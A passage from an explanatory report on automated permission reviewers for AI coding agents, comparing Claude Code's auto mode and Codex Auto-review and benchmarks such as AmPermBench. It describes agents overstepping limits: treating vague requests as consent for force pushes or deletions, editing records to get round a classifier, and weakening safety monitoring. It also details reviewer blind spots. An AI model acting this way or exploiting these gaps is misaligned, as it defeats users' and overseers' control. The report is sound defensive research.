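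Merging the verdicts also distorts the statistics. Suppose a system handles 100 actions, of which 80 comply with the rules, 5 break them, and 15 go unevaluated because the checker crashed. Among the evaluated actions, 94% complied. Counting the other 15 as compliant gives 95%, which hides the crashes, and counting them as violations gives 80%, which makes the agent look much worse than the evidence supports. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* excludes unevaluated actions from the calculation for this reason. A team that does this should report the number of unevaluated actions separately, because otherwise a checker that crashes on every hard case will appear to work very well.

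Some monitors have an inconclusive verdict that should not block the agent. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a monitor that returns "true" or "false" once its observations settle whether a whole run satisfies a rule, and "?" until then. For the rule "never send donor data outside the charity", one violating email makes the verdict "false". But the monitor can rarely return "true" while the agent can still send email, so a harmless session may stay at "?" until it ends. A gate that blocked on "?" would stop the agent at its first step. The gate must instead check whether the next action would break the rule.

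### Medical devices and the way down

United States law has had a worst-case default for medical devices since the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which created three classes. Class III is the highest and generally requires premarket approval, the most demanding form of review. Most manufacturers avoid premarket approval by submitting a 510(k), which argues that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called a predicate. Tyler explains in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on De Novo Process* that a new type of device goes into Class III automatically, however little risk it poses, because it has no predicate.

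In 1997 Congress added another way to move such a device to a lower class, the De Novo process, so that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and manufacturers would waste less money and effort on devices that simpler controls could make safe. According to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*, a manufacturer first had to submit a 510(k), receive a finding that its device was not equivalent to any existing one, and then ask for a new classification within 30 days. MedDeviceGuide, a trade site, reports that manufacturers rarely used the route in its early years.

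The FDA could not fix this by itself. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Streamlining the Review of Innovative Medical Devices* pointed out in June 2012 that the statute limited what the agency could change, and called on Congress to act. On 9 July, Congress let manufacturers apply for De Novo classification directly if they could find no predicate. The review time was set at four months, according to the law-firm network World Services Group.

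Targets like this can understate the wait. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists review-time goals of 60 to 320 days, depending on the type of submission, but the agency counts only the days on which it has an accepted submission under review. For submissions received in fiscal 2023, it met 15 of the 16 goals it could measure. It missed the goal for total time to a decision on premarket approvals, the heavy review that De Novo devices avoid.

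A device that moves to a lower risk class through De Novo can serve as a predicate, so one decision also helps later devices of the same type. The charity could reuse decisions in the same way. If the treasurer examines `merge_donors` and finds that it keeps a restorable copy of both records, the charity can store a lower risk class for the tool, so later merges need no prompt. The lower class should lapse when the supplier changes the tool.

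The other feature is a stricter test for staying in the top class, Class III. Missing information is enough to put a device there by default, but under the Federal Register's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), it is not enough to keep it there after a De Novo review. The device must also support life, matter substantially for preventing harm to health, or present a potentially unreasonable risk. Similarly, a reviewer who still cannot tell exactly what an agent's tool does could keep it in the top class if it pays suppliers, but not if it formats dates.

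Unlike a manufacturer, an agent has no commercial reason to ask for a lower class. A high default for agents therefore needs a named person who regularly reads the refusals, has the authority to lower a class, and has a deadline for doing so. Otherwise, the same harmless tools will keep producing prompts until somebody switches the check off.

### When there is nowhere safe to stop

As with a locked fire exit, the closed position can be the harmful one, especially for an agent in the middle of a task.

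Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer records to a new database in batches, deleting each batch from the old one as it goes. After 60,000 records, the classifier can't determine the risk of the next deletion and blocks it. The company's website still reads the old database, so 60,000 customers can no longer log in. Blocking the deletion prolongs the outage, even though the deletion looked like the dangerous step.

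Trofimov and Novikov give an example in which every step works but the result is wrong. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. The total is over budget, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Stopping the agent at that point would leave the loss in place.

An agent may also not know whether its last action took effect. If it tries to pay an invoice and the connection drops before it receives confirmation, paying again may pay the supplier twice, and assuming success may leave the supplier unpaid. Requesting a refund may return money that was never sent. Waiting avoids all three errors but leaves the invoice unresolved. Trofimov and Novikov argue that the agent cannot remove this problem, however careful it is, and that the payment tool must let it check what happened or repeat the request safely.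 MCP's four labels cannot fully describe either feature.

In an emergency repair, even a short delay does damage. Suppose a shop's database will run out of disk space in 20 minutes, and the shop can't take orders once that happens. The agent tries to delete old log files to free space, but the model that reviews its actions is down. Holding the deletion would protect some logs but make the outage certain.

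These cases are a reason to plan how the agent stops, instead of freezing it wherever it happens to be. They are a much weaker reason to let uncertain actions run, because a wrong deletion in the middle of a migration can do more harm than pausing.

### Timeouts, fallback reviewers and partial rollback

The easiest remedy is to order the work so that most stopping points are safe. The migrating agent could copy all the records, check the copy, switch the website over, and only then delete the originals. If a classifier blocked it at any stage, customers could still log in. For the trip, Trofimov and Novikov suggest asking for a quote or a reservation that expires by itself, so the agent can add up the total before it buys anything. This works only if the airline offers one.

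If an agent must wait for approval, the wait needs a time limit. AWS warns that approval systems without timeouts leave agents stalled indefinitely, and recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. The timeout has to expire before harm occurs. In the full-disk example, the first reviewer might have five minutes to respond and the second another five.

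If neither answers, the agent still has no permission to delete the logs, but it could take a smaller step that somebody approved in advance, such as moving them to another disk. Teams have to choose these fallbacks for each kind of task, because an old branch can safely be left alone but a filling disk can't. AWS also recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue, which would show teams that reviewers were falling behind before requests began to time out.

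An agent that stops should say where it stopped. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, gives no credit for halting silently partway through a task. The agent has to refuse explicitly or ask for clarification. If an agent halts a data migration after moving 60,000 records, whoever takes over needs to know that number and which batch was in progress.

Partial rollback means undoing the completed steps that can be undone. The agent could copy the 60,000 records back, or cancel the hotel. It should first confirm that each step happened, so that it does not refund a payment that never went through. Rollback also can't reverse effects outside the agent's control. For example, if a supplier has started work because of an offer, withdrawing the offer does not undo the work.

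A cautious classifier may also hold up the cleanup after a failed migration. Cleanup can involve deleting thousands of half-copied records, which looks like the kind of action the classifier is meant to stop. A team can avoid this by having a reviewer approve the undo steps together with the original plan, with the approval limited to records the agent created.

Rollback helps least when a task includes several irreversible steps on different systems, such as paying a supplier and sending a contract. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a crash between two such steps leaves only the first done, and that software above the tools cannot generally complete or undo the pair. Heavy review of such a task should cover all the irreversible steps and take place before the first one.

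## How do widely used coding agents decide what to stop?

Claude Code and Codex both let a second model answer most of the approval requests that used to go to the user, but they send it different actions. Claude Code's auto mode selects actions for review mainly by the kind of tool call. Codex runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces, and requests review when the agent asks to do something outside it.

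### Which actions reach auto mode's classifier

Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order and stops at the first step that decides whether it can run, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. It starts with the user's rules. If the user has allowed `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the command runs at once. Next, Claude Code approves most read-only actions, along with edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic allows those edits because users can review them in the project's version history. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

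Some files in the project folder can affect much more than the project. For example, Claude Code's settings files control what the agent may do without asking. Edits to such files go to the classifier even if one of the user's rules allows them.

Claude Code sends the most destructive deletions to the user instead of the classifier. If the agent tries to delete the home folder or the whole disk, a prompt in the terminal gives the user two minutes to respond. If nobody does, Claude Code denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead, so the agent can keep working unattended. After three unanswered prompts, it denies such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message. The check recognises only some ways of writing a deletion, so Anthropic advises against relying on it in place of a sandbox.

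### A quick filter and a slower second look

The classifier works in two stages. In stage 1, the model answers only yes or no on whether to block the action, without reasoning first, and it is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the action goes to stage 2, a form of heavy review in which the model gets the same material and is asked to reason carefully before deciding.

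The two stages use the same input apart from the final instruction, so stage 2 can reuse most of stage 1's computation. Most actions never reach stage 2, so they don't require the extra computation for reasoning. But stage 2 can only lift a block, so if stage 1 lets a dangerous action through, nothing later in the classifier catches it.

In both stages, Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what a command would do, whatever its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands together, they count as one action. The classifier compares the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.

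One current rule covers missing information. If a command deletes a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the conversation doesn't show what the variable contains, the classifier blocks the command because it can't tell what would be deleted. The agent can then write out the actual path and try again, so the block adds one retry but removes the uncertainty.

By contrast, the classifier doesn't block the agent from sending code to a repository (a project's shared store of code) just because the public might be able to read it. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its name, its host or the conversation suggests otherwise. This presumably avoids many false alarms, since programmers send code to repositories all day. Separate rules still protect passwords and personal data, but if the repository is actually public, the agent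 could publish confidential material that would have been fine in a private one.

### Why the classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose, because the agent might write that the user had already approved a deletion, and the classifier might accept this. It also removes the results of tool calls, where an attacker's text would usually enter the conversation.

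When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the longer transcript contained more of the agent's framing. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly requested, since it had no record of the requests.

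Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the agent's search results, which makes it harder to check where the agent got its information. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Without the search results, the classifier can't tell how many similar jobs there were, who owned them, or whether the agent found the job's identifier or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against planted instructions. The classifier still blocks such a deletion because the user never named the job.

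Anthropic has since added some facts from other sources to the classifier's input. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. The current version also supplies the project's written instructions for Claude, so a line such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the classifier.

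### What counts as permission

Anthropic separates hard denials, which apply whatever the user says, from soft denials, which the user can override. The built-in hard denial covers sending private data to outside parties, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Soft denials cover destructive actions such as a force push, which overwrites a project's history on a shared server.

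To override a soft denial in conversation, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" has no effect unless the user also names the branch. Each approval normally covers only one action. Users can also write standing exceptions into their settings, and a programmer's exception can override a soft denial set by their employer. An employer that wants a firm limit therefore has to use a hard denial or a separate rule that blocks the command before it reaches the classifier.

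Restrictions work similarly. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, and the agent can't lift the restriction by deciding that it's time to push. But Claude Code doesn't store the restriction as a rule, so the classifier has to find it in the conversation each time. When a conversation grows long, Claude Code may condense the earlier parts, which can remove the message containing the restriction. The classifier can't detect that the message is missing, so it may allow the push. A written rule in the settings avoids this.

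### Anthropic's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for stage 1 alone and for both stages together, on three sets of actions.

| | False alarms among 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses among 52 real overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1 alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary actions came from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. The 52 overeager ones came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. By these figures, stage 2 releases about 95% of the safe actions that stage 1 flags and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

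To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose 50 of every 10,000 actions that reach the classifier are dangerous. Stage 1 alone would raise about 846 false alarms among the 9,950 safe actions and miss about three dangerous ones. With both stages, there would be about 40 false alarms and eight or nine misses. Adding Stage 2 would therefore prevent about 806 unnecessary blocks but let through about five more dangerous actions, or roughly 155 fewer false alarms for each extra miss.

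That trade-off seems reasonable for most coding work, since stopping one action in twelve would make auto mode very tiresome. It looks much worse if the extra missed action could delete a live database, because 155 retries would be far less trouble than restoring the data.

This calculation combines rates from different datasets, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't predict what a particular team would see. The 17% is also imprecise, because it corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that somebody noticed. If the dangerous actions that nobody noticed are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

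In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the classifier might take this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every rewrite it found did more harm than good.

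This is why hard denials are useful. If the user's agreement can't make an action acceptable, the classifier can't allow the action by wrongly inferring that the user agreed. It still has to recognise the action as one of the forbidden kind. But hard denials are only practical for actions users almost never want, so they don't suit force-pushing, which programmers sometimes do want.

Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks. It concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every command, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

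### Changes to auto mode since March

The March figures describe an older classifier, which ran on Sonnet 4.6. The default model is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has added hard denials and more context. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped test some of these changes by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

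In a separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The figures of 17%, 12%, 11% and 7% don't show steady progress, because the dangerous actions were different. Only Apollo's before-and-after comparison shows an improvement, and it used deliberately hostile actions, which are a different problem from an overeager agent acting on a vague request.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm (rated 7 or above) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison measures harm in actual work, but users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because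 their work is riskier. The comparison also leaves out any harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

Anthropic commissioned a test from the company Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts to use planted instructions against auto mode succeeded. Simon Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant approval requests, but wanted more independent confirmation of the test result.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in late October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. According to the current documentation, auto mode is the default on every plan for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organisations that have applied Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and for programs that run it with no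 user present. In these unattended runs, it denies any action that would need approval unless the programmer has arranged for a rule or another program to approve it.

### Codex's sandbox and its reviewer

Codex first limits what commands can affect. By default, the agent has no network access, and the sandbox typically confines it to the current project, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) covers the sandbox's macOS, Linux and Windows versions.

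The sandbox fails closed for effects outside the project, without having to estimate how risky a command is. If an unfamiliar program tries to write to a folder outside the project, the operating system blocks the write, whatever the program is called and however the agent wrote the command.

Many useful actions, such as downloading a software package, need to cross the boundary. The agent asks for permission before taking them, and in Auto-review mode the request goes to a second Codex agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the other requests that go to this reviewer, including edits outside the permitted folders, visits to a new website in the agent's browser, and MCP calls that require approval because of the tool's labels or the user's settings.

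According to Trębacz and colleagues, a separate agent makes the decision because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which puts it under pressure to treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the proposed action should run. In April 2026 the reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, although in OpenAI's tests more powerful models had been better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted.

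The reviewer receives more than auto mode's classifier does. Its transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does. In the cancelled-job example, it might learn from the search results that the job belonged to a colleague. The drawback is that it also receives the agent's justifications and any hostile text in the results. In Anthropic's tests, leaving this material out worked better, but those tests used Anthropic's own classifier and set of overeager actions, so a different reviewer might make better use of it.

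The reviewer, also called "Guardian", records its reasons along with each decision and risk level. Vaughan (2026), in *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong*, warns that companies can lose these records if they don't set up logging to capture them. Without the records, a company can't later find out whether a request was approved, denied or never answered.

### What happened to 10,000 Codex actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this process with a snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

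Auto-review prevents many interruptions, but the snapshot doesn't show that it stopped anything dangerous. In a March 2026 sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer accepted 99.1%. If it wrongly rejects 0.9% of safe requests, it would deny six or seven out of 720 even if all were safe. Users may have approved some requests they should have refused, in which case a few of the rejections in that sample were correct.

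OpenAI used test cases, many of them synthetic, to study dangerous actions because its ordinary traffic contains few. The reviewer denied 90.3% of cases where an agent overreached, for instance by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of cases where an agent followed planted instructions to run hostile code or send data out. That rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included planted instructions to delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to actions that weren't serious enough to block, and say researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

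On the hard version of another test, MonitoringBench, the reviewer scored 96.1%. The reviewer gets credit for a sequence of actions if it would reject at least one of them. This is more lenient than requiring it to catch each dangerous action, and a rejection late in the sequence may come after the damage is done.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested their reviewers on different kinds of cases, so their miss rates for overeager actions, 9.7% and 17%, don't show that Codex has the better reviewer. OpenAI's cases were synthetic, while Anthropic's came from real sessions and numbered only 52. Anthropic's classifier missed a much smaller share of synthetic cases of data leaks than of real overeager actions, which suggests that the choice of cases strongly affects the miss rate. The false-alarm rates aren't comparable either, since OpenAI's covers only requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI also released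 a new version of Auto-review around the beginning of August, so its April figures may be out of date.

### Repeated denials and missing verdicts

Like auto mode, Codex returns the reason for a denial and lets the agent look for a safer approach. Both products limit the number of denials but count them differently. The figures for Codex come from OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026. A turn is the work an agent does in response to one user message.

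| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| **Denials in a row** | 3 | 3 |
| **Denials overall** | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| **At the limit** | Claude Code asks the user, or lets the agent continue if no user is present | Codex ends the turn |
| **No verdict from the reviewer** | Claude Code denies the action | Codex reports a timeout, separately from a denial |

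Auto mode stops an agent after 20 denials in total, so false alarms can eventually stop a harmless agent. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions, this will happen after about 5,000 reviewed actions. Codex's limit depends on the recent denial rate, so occasional false alarms in a long task won't trigger it. But an agent denied on every sixth request would have at most nine denials in any 50 reviews, and could carry on indefinitely under Codex. Auto mode would stop it after 120 reviewed actions.

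In unattended runs, Claude Code no longer ends the process when the agent reaches either limit. The blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long task when nobody is there to restart it, but it also means the limits no longer cap how many times the agent can try a dangerous action. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, at least one of five would get through about 61% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, since a classifier that blocks one version of an action is likely to block similar ones.

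When the reviewer gives no verdict, both products tell the agent that this is different from finding the action dangerous. Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Claude Code uses a different message for these denials, and can end the turn after ten consecutive responses from Anthropic's server without a verdict. When the classifier's answer is unreadable, Claude Code leaves the denial off the list of recently blocked actions, where the user could have approved it, so anyone who checks only that list for false alarms will miss these cases.

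Users can overrule a denial in either product. In Codex, the approval covers one retry of exactly the same action. The reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again if company policy doesn't let users approve that kind of action.

### What neither product reviews

In OpenAI's snapshot, about 93% of actions ran without review because they stayed inside the sandbox. The sandbox keeps their direct effects away from the rest of the machine, but it doesn't protect the project from the agent. Suppose a researcher keeps the only copy of survey results in the project folder, and the agent writes a script that overwrites them. Codex would ordinarily run the script without review, because the script changes only a file that the agent is allowed to change.

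In auto mode, the classifier would review the script because it is a shell command. But if the agent overwrote the results with its file-editing tool, the edit would go through without review, and the loss would be just as permanent. Both products treat work inside the project as low-risk, which is sensible when git holds an earlier version of every file but much less so otherwise.

Auto mode also lets the agent read most files without review, including files outside the project. The first time the agent tries to read outside the project in an interactive session, Claude Code asks the user for permission, and the user can block such reads from then on. If the user agrees, the main protection for private files is the classifier's check on whatever the agent later tries to send. Codex similarly relies on its network restrictions to keep data from leaving.

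Users create further gaps with their own rules. OpenAI (2026) lets its engineers' agents run certain common commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as one that lists proposed code changes. Claude Code similarly runs commands that match a narrow rule without first sending them to the classifier, and a rule written for a harmless command may also match a version with a destructive option. Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier regardless of such rules, but this delays each command.

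OpenAI gives the opposite advice to users who see too many reviews, suggesting that they widen the sandbox slightly or add precise rules for safe commands. Either change reduces false alarms and delay, but it also lets some actions run without review. A rule that allows one project's tests exempts far fewer actions than a blanket permission for Python.

Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review can't be relied on to catch an agent that deliberately hides its aims. Such an agent could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer receives no requests. They recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning as well. Anthropic regards such monitoring as a complement to auto mode because auto mode's classifier, by design, doesn't use the agent's reasoning. The classifier can therefore catch a harmful action even if the agent gives an innocent explanation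 for it, but it can't catch a harmful plan when each action looks harmless on its own.

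## Do automated reviewers let ambiguous actions through?

Automated reviewers often let ambiguous actions through in tests built from vague requests, usually because they misread what the user agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier detected the danger but took something in the conversation as approval without checking whether it covered the damage the action could do.

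### How a request becomes consent

Suppose a programmer proposes a change made up of fifteen small edits and tells the agent to "clean up the PR". The agent combines the edits into one on the programmer's machine, then issues a force push to replace the version on the shared server. If a colleague has added work there in the meantime, the push can erase it.

The classifier flags the force push as an action it should normally block, so it checks whether the user permitted it. The user did ask for changes to this PR, and combining edits is a common way to tidy up. But the same words could mean fixing typos in the description, and they don't mention a force push or the colleague's work. The request is evidence that the user agreed to some change, but the classifier treats it as permission for the force push.

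An earlier approval can mislead the classifier in the same way. If the user approved one force push an hour ago, the classifier may treat that as permission for the next one, although Anthropic points out that one approval doesn't establish a pattern.

A fail-closed rule doesn't help once the classifier has wrongly judged an action safe, and more careful reasoning may make that error more likely. In Anthropic's test of auto mode, the quick first stage stopped about six in ten of the overeager actions that the system missed, and the slower second stage then released them. This is weak evidence because it involves only about five actions, but reasoning does give a model more chances to produce a justification for allowing an action.

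Trębacz and colleagues say that most of their reviewer's misses on planted instructions involved actions that weren't serious enough to block, rather than mistakes about whether the user had consented. Some of those misses may be errors in the test's labels. But this explanation doesn't cover the separate cases of overreach. In attack tests, people and AI systems also misled the reviewer into allowing commands that the user hadn't approved, which is closer to Anthropic's problem.

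Agents also make this mistake. In October 2026, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, suggests that the user's words strongly affect auto mode's verdicts. To get verdicts on particular tool calls, the researchers had to instruct the agent to make them. Auto mode allowed some calls and denied others when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, but it allowed every call when the instruction was in the user's message. That is reasonable if the user asked for that exact call, but it makes it important to distinguish exact requests from vague ones.

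### A stress test with vague requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on this distinction in April 2026. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests covering four chores: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting old files from cloud storage. The requests vary in how explicitly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would affect other people. The most explicit name a single job to cancel, while the vaguest mention that stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers "could use some attention".

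For each request, an answer key lists what the agent may change, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment. Similar items that belong to other people sit next to the permitted ones. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with the answer key.

| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
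| **All 253 actions** | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| **The 160 that reached the classifier** | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| **The 93 file edits that skipped it** | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The classifier never received 36.8% of the actions, because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review. The simulated cluster and cloud storage kept their records as files in that folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the record instead. This gap matters for projects in which a file controls live systems, as is common in server configuration, but less for ordinary cloud storage, where editing a record in the project folder doesn't normally delete anything.

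The second row shows that the classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it received and 32% of the safe ones, so its decisions on these requests were no better than chance. Repeated attempts at the same blocked command somewhat inflated the 32% figure. In one session, the classifier blocked the deletion of a file that the user had asked the agent to delete, then allowed the same deletion when the agent ran it through a Python program.

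Auto mode still helped a little overall. The same model completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 38 with no permission checks. The improvement came from the classifier stopping some unauthorised restarts of live services.

### Which actions counted as unsafe

These figures depend on labels from Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, which judged each action against the answer key. A person checked 50 of the labels and disagreed with six. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing those six would lower the overall miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. But the person checked only a sample. If the same share of all 253 labels (12%) were wrong, that would be about 30 labels, and if all of them were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would fall to about 76%.

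The labels are also inconsistent across similar actions. In the published log, at least ten of the misses were edits that removed a stored file the user had authorised the agent to delete. The judge marked them unsafe because the agent had edited the record directly instead of using the proper command. In the job-cancellation task, similar edits to authorised jobs were labelled safe.

This inconsistency weakens one of the study's other conclusions. The miss rate was highest, at 94.4%, when the user named a single target, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier overlooks small, precise actions. But for two such requests in the log, all four misses involved the file the user had named, so the agent had the right target but used the wrong method.

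Another problem is that the broadest requests drop the word "my". The user asks the agent to delete "the stale cleanup-auth branches", and the answer key still counts deleting other people's branches as unauthorised, even though the user arguably requested some of those deletions. This doesn't explain most of the misses, though. In the job-cancellation task, auto mode missed 58% of unsafe actions when the request left out "my", and 57% and 46% at the two narrower levels that included it. In the branch and job requests, the user also told the agent to act without asking when it had enough information, which a classifier could take as general permission.

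Without the cloud-storage task, where the labels are weakest, auto mode still missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%. The conclusion that auto mode missed most unsafe actions is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 81%.

### Why 81% doesn't contradict 17%

Anthropic's 17% comes from real actions that somebody had noticed, many of which were probably conspicuous. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they say the two rates aren't comparable. Their overall figure also includes file edits that the classifier had no chance to stop, so their 70.3% figure, which excludes those edits, is the closer comparison.

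The classifier may also have lacked the information it needed. In one request, the user asks the agent to delete "my stale cleanup-auth branch". The project has matching branches labelled `alex` and `alice`. The user is Alex, but the request doesn't include that name. The agent could look it up, but auto mode removes the search results before the classifier reads the conversation. A command to delete Alice's branch therefore looks to the classifier much like a command to delete Alex's.

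A classifier that failed closed would block both commands or require confirmation of who owned the branch. It would raise more false alarms on requests like these, but each would result from missing information.

The two rates suggest that auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the type of work. A programmer who mostly edits their own project will seldom give the agent a choice between nearly identical targets with different owners. An administrator who cleans up shared servers may give it that choice every day, and so shouldn't rely on the 17% figure.

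### The same operation with and without permission

Some models interpret evidence of permission very well when that evidence is clear. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains fifty scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the permission changes. For example, a refund is lawful while an employee's authority to issue it is active, and forbidden once a manager has revoked that authority. Each scenario has two lawful versions and two forbidden ones, so a reviewer that always allows or always blocks gets half of them wrong. Three security experts labelled the 200 versions independently and agreed on 186 before discussing the rest.

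The researchers tested eight guardrails, which are models or programs that check an agent's actions, on 160 of these versions.

| Guardrail | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | Lawful operations allowed (of 80) | No usable answer (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| **GPT-OSS Safeguard** | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| **NeMo self-check** | 14 | 72 | 0 |
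| **Granite Guardian** | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| **PolicyGuard** | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| **Nemotron** | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| **Qwen3Guard** | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard did badly because it checks for harmful content, and a forbidden refund looks as harmless as a lawful one.

A harder set of 1,215 requests came from public examples for two access-control systems, which supplied the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly denied ten requests and wrongly approved one, letting a user named Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. His permission covered only the document. Auto mode's classifier makes the same kind of error when it treats "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push.

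Adding Safeguard as a second reviewer and requiring both to approve each request prevented that wrong approval. But the pair also rejected 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B alone had allowed.

Jing and colleagues also found that a guardrail can look cautious because its output is broken. They asked Qwen3.5-9B to list the policy's requirements and the supporting evidence along with its decision. No forbidden operations ran, but only 10 of the 80 lawful ones did. The program blocked an operation whenever it couldn't read the model's answer, which accounted for 58 of the 80 forbidden operations it stopped. When the researchers forced the model to use a valid format, 71 lawful operations ran and still no forbidden ones. In three later runs with some randomness in the answers, the repaired version allowed six, none and three forbidden operations.

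In this study, every request was either lawful or forbidden, and the model received the policy and the evidence it needed to decide. AmPermBench tests whether a model notices that evidence is missing, which is harder. A model that excels at the first task can still do poorly on AmPermBench.

Even a reviewer that knows exactly what the user permitted also needs to know what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files before rebuilding a program. The command deletes only those files in one project, but it deletes the source code and its history in another project with different build instructions. The user's request and the command are identical in both projects, so a reviewer that reads only those has to allow the command in both or block it in both.

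Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool in this way. They tested six existing systems, and between 35.3% and 94.1% of the tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. Auto mode was one of the six, but it used a substitute model as its classifier, so the results don't measure Anthropic's product.

### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

A model may also fail to use what it knows. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) turned each of 328 records of agents taking risky actions in simulated tasks into three tests. In one record, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

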